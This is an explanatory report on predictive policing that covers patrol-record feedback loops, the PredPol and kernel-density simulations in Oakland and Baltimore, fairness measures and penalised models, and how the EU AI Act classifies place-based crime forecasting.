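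Deterrence counteracts the feedback loop between patrols and crime records because prevented crimes add no records. With a 5 percent detection rate, a patrol that prevented more than about 7 percent of burglaries would leave its area with fewer records than the unpatrolled area. Following a map based on those records would then move the patrol away. With a 50 percent detection rate, the patrol would have to prevent 43 percent of crime to have the same effect, a larger reduction than the experiments in Pittsburgh and Philadelphia found.

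### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum of HRDAG and William Isaac looked for the feedback loop in drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's police records to forecast drug crime for every day of 2011. They chose drug crime because they could also estimate it from a national health survey, without using police data. They applied the survey's results to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's real make-up, to estimate how many drug users lived in each cell.

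Neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mainly with the number of people living in each area. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to the neighbourhoods with the most arrests. Black residents would have received targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

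This first result shows an algorithm repeating a pattern already in the data. It doesn't involve a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols had not yet added any records. To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the number of crimes observed in each targeted cell and used the larger numbers in later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and untargeted cells grew over the year, compared with a run that used the original records.

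The size of that growth depends on the 20 percent figure, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. The growth should eventually level off, as it does in the two-area example, because a cell that officers visit every day gets only 20 percent more records than before.

In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum responds to the objection that people don't always use drugs at home. She cites research that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and notes that about 65 percent of the Oakland incidents were for possession. About a third were for other offences, including dealing, and a user's home address is a poor guide to where those happen. If dealing was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, some of the difference between the two maps could be real. But the feedback test doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, because adding records wherever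 patrols go would distort the data even if the original records were perfectly representative.

Lum and Isaac tested PredPol but not a hot-spot map, so their study can't show whether PredPol is more prone to feedback than KDE or a simple count. They say their conclusions apply to any algorithm that uses unadjusted police records. In Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum says she would prefer police to use pins on a map, because everyone can see what is on it. A pin map would make the bias easier to notice, but it would not stop the feedback loop. If the pins covered only the past month, the records could become distorted faster than with PredPol.

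### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model from probability theory to work out the long-term result of this feedback loop. Each ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only officer to the area of that colour, so an area with 60 percent of the records has a 60 percent chance of getting that day's patrol. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

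If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols eventually settles down, but where it settles depends on the starting records and on luck. If the model starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so the police never learn that the crime rates are equal.

If the crime rates differ, the chance that the next new record comes from B is

$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

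where *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers of balls, and λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> are the chances that an officer finds a crime on a visit. The formula counts B's advantage twice, because B has more crime to find and also gets more visits as its records build up. Ensign and colleagues prove that if officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B will eventually get all the patrols. A fair share for B would be 52 percent.

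This shift toward B can be extremely slow, however. If each area started with 100 records, the officer would typically have to find trillions of crimes before B got 90 percent of the patrols. The urn keeps every ball, so each new ball affects patrols less than the last. A method that uses only recent records has fewer of them, so its patrol assignments can change much faster.

Ensign and colleagues tested this using two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier area, which should have received 57 percent of them. The researchers report similar results when no balls disappeared, probably in part because the gap between these areas is much larger than the gap between 10 and 11 percent.

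Reported crimes greatly weaken this effect. If reported and detected crimes have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland area 60 percent of patrols instead of 57. In the case of 10 and 11 percent, B gets 53.6 percent instead of 52.4. The result that one area gets every patrol therefore applies to records that contain only detected crime.

But the urn model divides patrols in proportion to records, and a PredPol map sends directed patrols only to the top-ranked cells. Under the PredPol rule, an area with 51 percent of the records in the two-area example gets the only patrol. Reported crimes limit how distorted the records become, but a small distortion can still determine which area gets a patrol.

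### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data rather than the forecasting model. Suppose an officer spends 90 of every 100 days in area A and 10 in area B, and detects one crime a day in either place. The police would discard 90 percent of the crimes detected in A and 10 percent of those detected in B, which leaves 9 records from each area. They would keep all crimes reported by the public.

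This discards 82 of the 100 detected crimes. A less wasteful approach is to keep them all and give each crime less weight the more often officers patrol its area. Survey statisticians do the same when some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

The researchers also tried the correction on PredPol's formula, using the previous 180 days of records. They ran 300 simulations of one year each. Without the correction, the split of patrols between two areas varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, the split still fluctuated, but around the right level.

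A police force would find this harder than the simulation suggests. It would have to label each record as reported or detected and keep accurate logs of patrol time. Every area would also need some chance of a patrol, because weighting the records can't recover crimes from a place where officers never look. A force that patrols only the top twenty cells on a map would therefore have to send some patrols to other cells at random. The small random changes in HunchLab's maps may have helped with this. HunchLab's creator, Robert Cheetham, told The Markup that the company also tried to even out the number of forecasts for each neighbourhood, to avoid a vicious cycle.

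The correction also assumes that reports reflect the true amount of crime in each area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work if people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes than people in others.

### Hot spots from random data

Chapman and colleagues argue that the model itself favours near repeats, and they tested whether it would create hot spots where none existed. They scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and ran PredPol's formula every day. In most runs, police recorded a baseline of about 30 percent of crimes, and more in cells with high scores. The increase was largest in cells at least two standard deviations above the average score, and cells at least two standard deviations below it got no increase.

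The feedback loop between patrols and records was visible by the tenth day. By day 48 the cells had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still random everywhere. Cells that had a few extra crimes by chance got more police attention, which added records and kept their scores high. When police routinely recorded more crimes and patrols could add fewer records, the cells did not split. When patrols added no records at all, the model usually classed everything as background crime, which was correct.

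This last result suggests that the model doesn't create hot spots without the patrols. Semsar and colleagues make this point and also object that the simulation sent police to the ten highest-ranked regions, so hot spots would have formed even if the model had ranked every region equally. If so, the limited number of patrols could be the cause rather than the model.

Chapman and colleagues describe the sliding scale above, not a fixed ten, but the objection also applies to the sliding scale. When scores are close together, their standard deviation is small, so tiny differences between cells can still produce large differences in recording. The rule for sending police turned chance differences into unequal attention, regardless of how much the model contributed to the scores.

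A hot spot can appear in the two-area example without a forecasting model. If the police tossed a coin to choose an area and then stayed there, that area would still have 7 recorded crimes a day and the other 4. If they switched areas every day regardless of the records, each area would average 5.5. Police have too few patrols to cover every place, and the loop begins when they use the resulting records to decide where to go next. The forecasting method still matters because it affects which places get patrols first and how long the patrols stay.

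Chapman and colleagues' random data also contained far more crime than a real city. In one version, the grid had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell. The Southwest division of Los Angeles has almost as many cells but had only about eight relevant crimes a day. They also tried a more realistic version, which they describe as Kent data although it came from Hackney, in London. With so few crimes, there was less self-reinforcement, but recorded crime also had little relation to true crime. They call the results on feedback inconclusive.

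The risk also depends on how many extra records it takes to change the model. Semsar and colleagues describe a study in which Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, added between 2 and 20 percent more crimes to a dataset to imitate biased recording. The model's estimated settings changed by more than one standard deviation once he had added 10 percent. A smaller change could still move cells across the cut-off for patrols.

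### Simulating the long run

All these simulations depend on assumptions about detection and reporting that the researchers could not check against a full record of crime. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents software for finding out which assumptions matter most. The user specifies the system's settings, a measure of fairness, and a model of how each decision changes the conditions for later decisions. The software simulates many combinations of settings over time, repeating each simulation until the average result is reasonably precise. It then ranks the settings by how much they affect long-term fairness.

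The researchers use predictive policing as one of three case studies, alongside bank loans and opioid risk scores. They stress that the model of the world doesn't have to be accurate for the approach to be useful. For example, a police force could vary the detection rate, reporting rate and data window together in the model, find which one had the greatest effect, and then measure that one on its own streets.

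With real crime data, the feedback loop can also be less steady than in the urn model. In Semsar and colleagues' 300-day Baltimore simulation, inequality sometimes fell for a while as crime moved, and KDE using a year of data usually changed most slowly. The simulation leaves out deterrence, so it can't show whether patrols would have prevented enough crime to weaken the loop.

### PredPol's reply

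PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company used crimes "as reported to the police by the victims themselves" and advised police forces not to forecast drug offences or other crimes that officers have discretion to record. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make a similar argument in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They accept that a feedback loop may be possible with reported crime, but say it would direct police to places where residents are calling for help.

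This is a strong reply for burglary and car theft, which officers rarely discover themselves. The Los Angeles trial used only crimes of this kind, so a drug arrest in one of the boxes could not affect the next day's map. Brantingham and colleagues found about twice as many arrests in the model's boxes as in the analysts', but the model's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in both sets of boxes in two of the three divisions. In the third, Foothill, the rate was lower in the model's boxes, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9. This comparison can't rule out a loop, because if the crime figures include crimes that officers discovered, more patrol would raise both the arrests and the crime count, and the ratio might not change.

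The commercial software's automatic data feeds sometimes included incidents recorded by officers as well as victims' reports, according to police and outside experts who spoke to The Markup. In Elgin, Illinois, police made 121 arrests at the Buena Vista housing complex in under three years, some for outstanding warrants and trespassing. The deputy chief said that these incidents went into the algorithm, along with emergency calls. He said officers were often at the complex because of two police programmes, not because of the forecasts. Patrols unrelated to the software can therefore still affect its forecasts.

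Some police forces also ignored the advice about drug crime, or never received it. The Markup found four that used PredPol to forecast drug crime between 2018 and 2021. One was Piscataway, New Jersey, where the software made nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts. The police chief there did not recall any instructions about which crimes to leave out. The company may not always have discouraged the practice. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes the company could forecast for San Francisco. The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* notes that police in Kent used PredPol to forecast nuisance crimes, which raise the same problem because officers can choose whether to record many of them.

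Victims' reports can also misrepresent crime. In 2020, Americans reported only 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) point out that PredPol's defenders have not shown these reports to be free of bias. In their simulation of Bogotá, unequal reporting alone skewed the forecasts.

One way PredPol's forecasts could start the feedback loop is by leading officers to make more arrests, but there is little direct evidence on whether they did. The Markup (2021) compared forecasts with more than 270,000 arrests from 11 American police departments. Arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same on days with a forecast as on days without one.

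This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but officers may have ignored many of the forecasts. In Los Angeles, the inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations. A comparison between days would also miss feedback that builds slowly. If the software sends officers to the same place most days, they may get into the habit of going there and keep adding records even on days when the software does not select it.

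## Who receives more police under each method

A patrol plan can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. In their Baltimore simulation, Semsar and colleagues used four:

- The racial gap in police share is the difference between the average Black neighbourhood's share of the city's officers and the average White neighbourhood's share.
- The racial gap in police-to-crime ratio adjusts for crime. A neighbourhood's ratio is its share of officers divided by its share of crime, so a ratio of 1 means police in proportion to crime. The gap is the difference between the average ratios of Black and White neighbourhoods.
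- The Gini coefficient of police numbers ignores race. It is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same number of officers, and close to 1 if one neighbourhood out of many has them all.
- The Gini coefficient of police-to-crime ratios does the same for the ratios.

A neighbourhood counts as Black if Black residents are its largest racial group. Both racial gaps measure only the size of the difference, so a gap of 5 points could mean that either group gets more police.

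To calculate the Gini coefficient for *n* neighbourhoods, sort their values *x* from smallest to largest, write down the running totals, and add those up to get *S*. Then

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\left(n + 1 - \frac{2S}{\sum x}\right)$$

Suppose a city has 100 officers and four neighbourhoods. Its two Black neighbourhoods have 40 and 20 crimes, and its two White ones have 30 and 10. The table compares three ways to divide the officers.

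| Plan | Officers in Black areas | Officers in White areas | Gap in police share | Gap in ratio | Gini, police | Gini, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.29 |
| In proportion to crime | 40 and 20 | 30 and 10 | 10 points | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Busiest area of each group only | 50 and 0 | 50 and 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Assigning equal numbers of officers to each neighbourhood leaves no racial gap in police share, but White neighbourhoods get more police per crime. Assigning officers in proportion to crime equalises police per crime but creates a racial gap in police share. The last plan also has no racial gap in police share, although half the neighbourhoods get no officers. When recorded crime differs between groups, no plan can both equalise police share and assign police in proportion to crime.

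None of the measures can show whether more police is a benefit or a burden. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander's argument that White communities often see police presence as safety, while in Black neighbourhoods it can cause fear and tension.

### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues tested PredPol's 2015 formula, one-month KDE and one-year KDE on Baltimore's crime records. They simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019, starting with records of every real crime from the year before. Each day had four steps:

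1. The method scored each neighbourhood from the crimes in its records.
2. The simulation placed officers according to the scores. With PredPol, a neighbourhood with twice the score had twice the chance of getting each officer.
3. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting each real crime in the neighbourhood that day. Two officers together would detect 75 percent of them, and three would detect 87.5 percent.
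4. The simulation added the detected crimes to the records. In half the settings it also added crimes reported by the public, a random 40 percent of the total.

The researchers tested eight settings, one for each combination of number of officers (40 or 400), crime types (all or aggravated assault alone), and records (with or without public reports). They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

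#### Accuracy

Accuracy here means the share of all crimes that officers detected. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and the second highest in the other. One-month KDE was the least accurate in six.

Across the eight settings, PredPol detected 13.1 percentage points more of the crime than a typical hot-spot map, made using KDE with one month of data, but only 1.3 points more than KDE with one year of data. The longer data period therefore removed about nine-tenths of PredPol's lead. The Los Angeles and Kent trials left out a comparison close to this one. Time weights may not explain all of the remaining lead, because PredPol also scored each neighbourhood separately, while KDE spread crimes across neighbourhood borders.

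This kind of accuracy also differs from a hit rate because it rewards spreading officers out. Suppose one neighbourhood has ten crimes and another has eight. Two officers in the first would detect 7.5 crimes on average, while one officer in each would detect nine. A method that ranked the neighbourhoods perfectly but sent both officers to the top one would therefore do worse than a method that split them.

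That probably explains much of the strong link the researchers found between accuracy and an even spread of police. They found no consistent link between accuracy and the racial gaps.

#### Average fairness

PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings and in police-to-crime ratio in six. KDE with one year of data had the largest gap in police share in six settings and in police-to-crime ratio in seven. The extra eleven months of data therefore made KDE more accurate but less racially fair.

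The differences in police share were tiny, however. PredPol's gap was on average 0.0003 smaller than one-year KDE's, or about an eighth of an officer per neighbourhood even with a force of 400.

The ratio gap is harder to interpret. PredPol's was 3.4 smaller than one-year KDE's, a very large difference on a scale where 1 means police are allocated in proportion to crime. The difference is probably this large because many neighbourhoods have no crime on a given day, especially when the data include only aggravated assault. The researchers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and on those days the ratio depends heavily on it.

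The methods differed more clearly in the Gini coefficient of police numbers. One-month KDE spread police least evenly in all eight settings. PredPol spread them most evenly in six, and one-year KDE did in the other two. The coefficient was 0.22 higher for one-month KDE than for PredPol, but only 0.03 higher for one-year KDE than for PredPol. As with accuracy, most of the difference between one-month KDE and PredPol came from the amount of data.

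Semsar and colleagues repeated the simulation with the public reporting 20 or 60 percent of crimes, and the average rankings mostly stayed the same. But all eight settings use the same city and the same 300 days of crime, so they are not independent tests.

#### Change over the 300 days

PredPol did less well on trends. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each result got worse during the simulation.

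| What got worse | PredPol | One-month KDE | One-year KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Gini coefficients | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 6 | 3 |

(The accuracy figure for one-year KDE is an inference. The journal article and Semsar and colleagues' preprint both give one-month KDE two different figures, 75 and 37.5 percent of settings, and give one-year KDE none. The 37.5 percent almost certainly belongs to one-year KDE.)

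In six settings, both Gini measures also changed most slowly under one-year KDE. PredPol was the most accurate method on the first day in half of the settings, but one-year KDE was the most accurate on the last day in 75 percent of them. A single day's crimes are a weak basis for ranking methods, but the trends in accuracy are consistent with these results.

Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol could become less fair and less accurate than KDE over a longer run. That is possible, but a faster change doesn't prove it, because in the two-area example of the feedback loop all the methods ended with the same distortion and differed only in how soon they reached it.

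One-year KDE also stayed stable partly because the simulation started with complete crime records. Records from January 2019 onward included only crimes that officers detected or the public reported. On day 300, a one-year window still held about 65 days of complete records. If officers detected 20 percent of crimes and nobody reported any, those 65 days would supply about half the crimes on the map. One-month KDE lost its last complete records after a month. A police force never has complete records, so its one-year map would not have this advantage.

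The seasons could also affect the trends, because the simulation ran from January to late October and did not cover a full year.

Some of the improvements may also be temporary. Whenever a racial gap narrowed, police were shifting towards the group that had started with fewer police. If the shift continued, the gap would close and then widen in the other direction.

#### Which neighbourhoods gained police

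That shift was often towards White neighbourhoods when the methods used all crime types, but PredPol's was usually towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assault. In most of the simulations, Black neighbourhoods still got more police on average.

The researchers also listed the neighbourhoods that most often had a much larger share of police than of crime. For aggravated assault, nine of the ten were Black neighbourhoods, and the other was Downtown. For all crime types, PredPol's list was mostly White neighbourhoods and included Canton and Mount Vernon. White neighbourhoods made up two of the six on the one-month KDE list and one of the four on the one-year KDE list.

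Before the simulation began, White neighbourhoods accounted for a much larger share of all crime in the areas with the most crime than of aggravated assault there. A police force can therefore change who gets more patrols by changing which crimes it counts, without changing its method.

Semsar and colleagues contrast their result with the Oakland simulation, in which PredPol concentrated police in Black neighbourhoods. But the Oakland simulation used drug crime data, while "all crime types" in the Baltimore study means Part 1 crimes, the FBI's category of serious offences such as robbery, burglary and theft. Part 1 crimes don't include drug possession, so both results can be right.

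#### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated patrols never prevented a crime, so the feedback loop may be weaker on real streets.

The simulation also assigned officers by neighbourhood and gave low-scoring neighbourhoods some chance of receiving them. A real PredPol map marks only the highest-scoring small cells, so police would probably be spread less evenly, which could change which method looks fairest.

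In half the settings, the records contained no public reports, which is unrealistic for most serious crime. The other half were based on the assumption that people everywhere report the same share of crimes.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues dropped that last assumption in their 2021 simulation of Bogotá. According to Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes with a self-exciting model and adjusted the number in each district to match how often its residents were victims. They then removed some of these crimes according to each district's reporting rate. They used the rest to make forecasts with a self-exciting model and a moving average, which weights every crime in its window equally.

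Both methods marked fewer hot spots in districts where people reported less, whatever the true amount of crime. The simulation had no patrols, so a feedback loop could not have caused this.

Giving recent crimes more weight doesn't correct for differences in how often residents report crime. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and residents report 60 percent of them in the first and 30 percent in the second. A one-month map shows 60 burglaries in the first district and 30 in the second, and a one-year map shows 720 and 360. If reporting rates stay the same over time, the reporting gap affects old and new crimes equally, so any set of time weights gives the first district about twice the score.

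Unequal reporting can also counteract the distortion from patrols, because residents report less crime where they don't trust the police or don't expect help from them. The same neighbourhood can have too many records of drug possession and too few of burglary.

### The neighbourhoods PredPol selected

Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) details a joint investigation with The Markup that compared PredPol's real forecasts for 38 American police agencies with census data. For each agency, the reporters compared the 5 percent of census block groups that received the most forecasts with the agency's whole area. A block group usually has between 600 and 3,000 residents.

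| Group | Agencies where its share was higher in the most-targeted block groups |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 |
| Households with incomes of $45,000 or less | 27 of 38 |
| Households with incomes over $200,000 | 8 of 38 |

On average, the Black share of residents in the most-targeted block groups was 28 percent higher than in the agency's whole area, and the White share was 17 percent lower. Across all of an agency's block groups, the link between race and the number of forecasts was usually weak, but it varied a lot from place to place.

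Some areas averaged several forecasts a day. In Decatur, Georgia, two block groups with a third of the area's low-income households each got more than 11,000 forecasts in almost three years, or over ten a day. At Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast 3,276 assaults over 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeated forecasts.

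PredPol's boxes are much smaller than block groups, so the reporters also looked at individual blocks in areas where the population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of 46 majority-White block groups, the forecasts were mostly for blocks where a higher share of residents were Black or Latino than in the block group as a whole. The sample was small, but the result is a reason for caution about Baltimore, where officers sent to a White neighbourhood might have patrolled its least White streets.

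The study compares the forecasts with who lived in each place, but not with the number of crimes victims reported there. PredPol may have selected these neighbourhoods because the records were biased, because more people there were victims of crime, or both. The reporters also didn't draw a hot-spot map from the same records, so the results show who would have received PredPol's patrols but not whether an ordinary hot-spot map would have distributed patrols differently. A one-year count might well have selected many of the same places, because PredPol's background rate also depends on a long record.

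### Arrests and victims

An area that gets more patrols doesn't necessarily get more arrests. The two main studies of arrests under PredPol reach different conclusions, partly because they make different comparisons.

Brantingham and colleagues compared the model's map with the analysts' maps in the Los Angeles trial. They found no significant difference in the racial mix of people arrested, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. If the mix were the same under both maps, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70 percent of the time across divisions and 40 percent of the time inside the boxes.

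The model's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes and a similar racial mix, so there were roughly twice as many arrests of Black and Latino people in the model's boxes. But total arrests did not rise in any of the three divisions, so the model's map may have changed the location of arrests more than their number.

This is useful evidence that PredPol did not make racial disparities much worse than the analysts did. It can't show that either map was fair, because officers could have treated people unequally under both. The researchers also counted all arrests together, which could hide a difference in arrests for minor offences, where officers have the most discretion. Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol.

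*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares places that had PredPol patrols with similar places that did not. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where each district received 24 boxes to patrol per shift. On 20 November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used for the day shift's forecasts. This changed which boxes officers received, but the software kept producing boxes based on the old list of crimes in the background.

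Jabri could therefore compare the old boxes before the change, when officers received them, with the old boxes afterwards, when they did not. The comparison accounts for places that were on both lists and for permanent differences between boxes. It still assumes that nothing else changed at the same time that affected the two sets of boxes differently. The official in charge said the date of the change was effectively random.

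Directed patrols reduced serious violent and property crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. If each box counts for one shift, this is about one fewer crime for every 14 shifts in a district. Jabri also found signs that patrols increased recorded traffic incidents.

Patrols reduced arrests of White people for serious violent crime, which widened the gap between Black and White arrest rates. The gap also widened for traffic incidents, and there was weaker evidence that this came from more arrests of Black people.

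The Los Angeles and Jabri studies are compatible, because directed patrols could widen racial gaps in arrests by about the same amount whether an analyst or a model chose the places. Jabri's study suggests that adding patrols can be unfair even if the forecasts are accurate. It doesn't compare PredPol with an ordinary hot-spot map, so it can't show that PredPol widened the gaps more than hot-spot policing would have.

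The effect on arrests may also depend on tactics. In Pittsburgh, police policy was for officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities. They also report 39.7 percent fewer Black and other non-White victims of serious violence in hot spots with extra patrols than in those without. That percentage is very uncertain because the total difference was only 24 crimes, but people who live in hot spots may also gain the most from police protection.

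The data window affects who gets that protection. Fitzpatrick and colleagues write that chronic hot spots are mostly large commercial areas and the homes next to them, while temporary ones appear all over a city, including in small residential areas. A map based on short-term increases would therefore spread patrols among more residents but prevent fewer crimes.

### Adjusting the model for fairness

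Instead of choosing a different method, a police force could include fairness in the forecasting model. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, did this with PredPol's formula. They first measured how much patrol each racial group *m* would receive per resident:

$$p_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{residents of group } m \text{ in the chosen cells on day } t}{\text{residents of group } m \text{ in the city}}$$

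If 3 percent of Hispanic residents and 1 percent of White residents live in the chosen cells on an average day, Hispanic residents get three times as much patrol per person. This is another measure of fairness, and it does not account for crime.

The ordinary model chooses its settings to maximise *L*, the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits past crimes. The fair model maximises

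$$L - \chi \sum_{m>m'}(p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

The sum is of the squared differences in patrol between each pair of groups. χ (chi) determines how much accuracy the model gives up to reduce these differences, and setting it to zero restores the ordinary model. The researchers also made each cell's background rate depend on its past crime and on the number of Black, White and Hispanic residents. The fair model can then lower the scores of cells where a group would otherwise get too much patrol. This requires data on race, which PredPol's commercial software did not use.

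Both models were fitted to Indianapolis crimes from 2012 and tested on crimes from 2013. Each day they chose 50 cells of 300 by 300 metres, with separate forecasts for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Under the ordinary model, Black residents would have received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as White residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. Under the fair model, patrol per person was almost equal for robbery and car theft, but Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more than White residents for assault and burglary.

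The fair model was much less accurate. Depending on the crime, the ordinary model's PAI was 30 to 250 percent higher. Both models chose the same number of cells, so the fair model's cells contained 23 to 71 percent fewer crimes. Its PAI was still at least 6, far better than random patrol. The researchers suggest that the fair model may also beat human analysts, but they compare it with analysts in Los Angeles, and PAIs from different cities are not comparable.

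Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, used a different technique and also expects patrols to cover much less crime. In a hypothetical example, when patrols were matched to each group's share of the population, the chosen areas had 17 crimes instead of 30.

Semsar and colleagues suggest that fairness need not reduce accuracy, because some of their Baltimore settings were both fairer and more accurate than others. But those settings also differed in the number of officers, the crimes and the method, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a force makes one model fairer and changes nothing else.

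The same problem affects *Cleansing Data and Bias within Predictive Policing Algorithms* (2025), in which Arellano, Chen and other University of Maryland students report that their fairness-aware model was both more accurate and fairer than PredPol. But their model also used newer machine learning techniques, which could have more than made up for the accuracy lost by making it fairer.

Whether the fair model is really less accurate depends on the crime records. If police have recorded too much crime in minority neighbourhoods, the ordinary model looks accurate partly because it predicts where they will do so again. If the records are right and more people in those neighbourhoods are victims of crime, the fair model reduces their protection. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and leave the question to further research.

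PredPol never adopted the fairness penalty. Its chief executive told The Markup that the penalty would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". This objection, like the company's reply about feedback loops, is stronger for burglary than for drug crime.

Wheeler proposes a more modest goal than equality, which is to keep the forecasts from worsening the existing racial disparity in contact with the police. A force could meet this goal with less loss of accuracy, but the existing disparity would remain.

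## How laws and police rules treat the two methods

Some laws treat crime forecasting differently from mapping past crimes, but neither the EU's AI Act nor Oakland's ban on predictive policing limits how old the records may be or how much weight an old crime may get. The AI Act's definition of an AI system depends largely on whether software learns from data, while Oakland's definition of predictive policing depends on whether software predicts crime or only displays recorded crimes. A police force could therefore change how either law classifies its software without changing where it sends patrols.

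### The EU ban on predictions about people

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or a person's traits to predict whether that person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat place-based prediction as outside the ban because it does not, in principle, assess a specific individual. One of their examples is a system that uses past crime rates to score areas of a city for burglary or knife crime, to help police decide where to patrol. That description could fit PredPol or a hot-spot map.

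The ban may apply, however, if a place's score becomes part of a person's profile. If software gives a man a higher risk score because he lives in a cell with many burglaries, the Commission treats it as a system that assesses people. This is true whether the cell's score came from KDE or a self-exciting model.

The guidelines are less clear about the reverse case, in which police use data about people to map places. An EU force might mark streets near the homes of prolific offenders, as the analyst in Kent did by hand. If its software chose those streets by first predicting each person's risk of offending, whether the ban applied would depend on what those predictions were based on.

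*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the EU AI Act means. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5, so there were no cases to show what the ban covers.

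The European Union amended the Act in 2026 but left Article 5(1)(d) and the definition of an AI system unchanged. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). High-risk systems include police systems that assess a person's risk of offending using more than profiling alone. A map that scores only places probably falls outside these rules as well.

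The amendment also adds Article 4a, which lets organisations that supply or use AI process sensitive personal data, such as race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk group, the article emphasises cases where outputs influence later inputs, which is how patrols distort crime records. It does not oblige these organisations to look for bias, and it applies only if other data, such as anonymised data, would not be enough. A force can usually check which neighbourhoods get patrols from census counts, but it needs data about individuals to check who gets arrested there.

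### Whether a density map counts as AI

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The guidelines do not mention crime maps, but some of their examples are similar.

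One example is a database query for all customers who bought a product in the last month. Selecting all burglaries from the past 30 days is the same operation. Another example is forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, which resembles a seven-day crime count. A plain count, or a KDE map with a bandwidth an analyst set by hand, is therefore probably not an AI system. Adding fixed time weights would not change this, because the software would still be following a rule that a person wrote, such as halving a crime's weight every ten days.

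The guidelines also exclude software that only visualises data. The Commission's example is a dashboard that shows sales by region without recommending which products to promote. This exclusion is less useful to a police force, because a map that marks twenty cells for tonight's patrol also recommends where to send officers.

The self-exciting model is more likely to count as AI, because its software estimates θ, the mean delay and every background rate from past crimes. But KDE software can also learn from data, as when Hu and colleagues had it set the bandwidths from past burglaries in Baton Rouge. Whether a method meets the definition depends mostly on whether people or software set these values, and a police force can choose either for a hot-spot map.

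The Commission's guidelines exclude from the definition of AI any system whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. In Pittsburgh, a 12-month crime count forecast violent crime better than a self-exciting model did. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the model might not qualify as AI in Pittsburgh but might qualify in a city where it forecast better than the count. Long-established use can also point towards exclusion. The Commission gives logistic regression, the method behind the Shreveport forecasts, as an example of a well-established technique.

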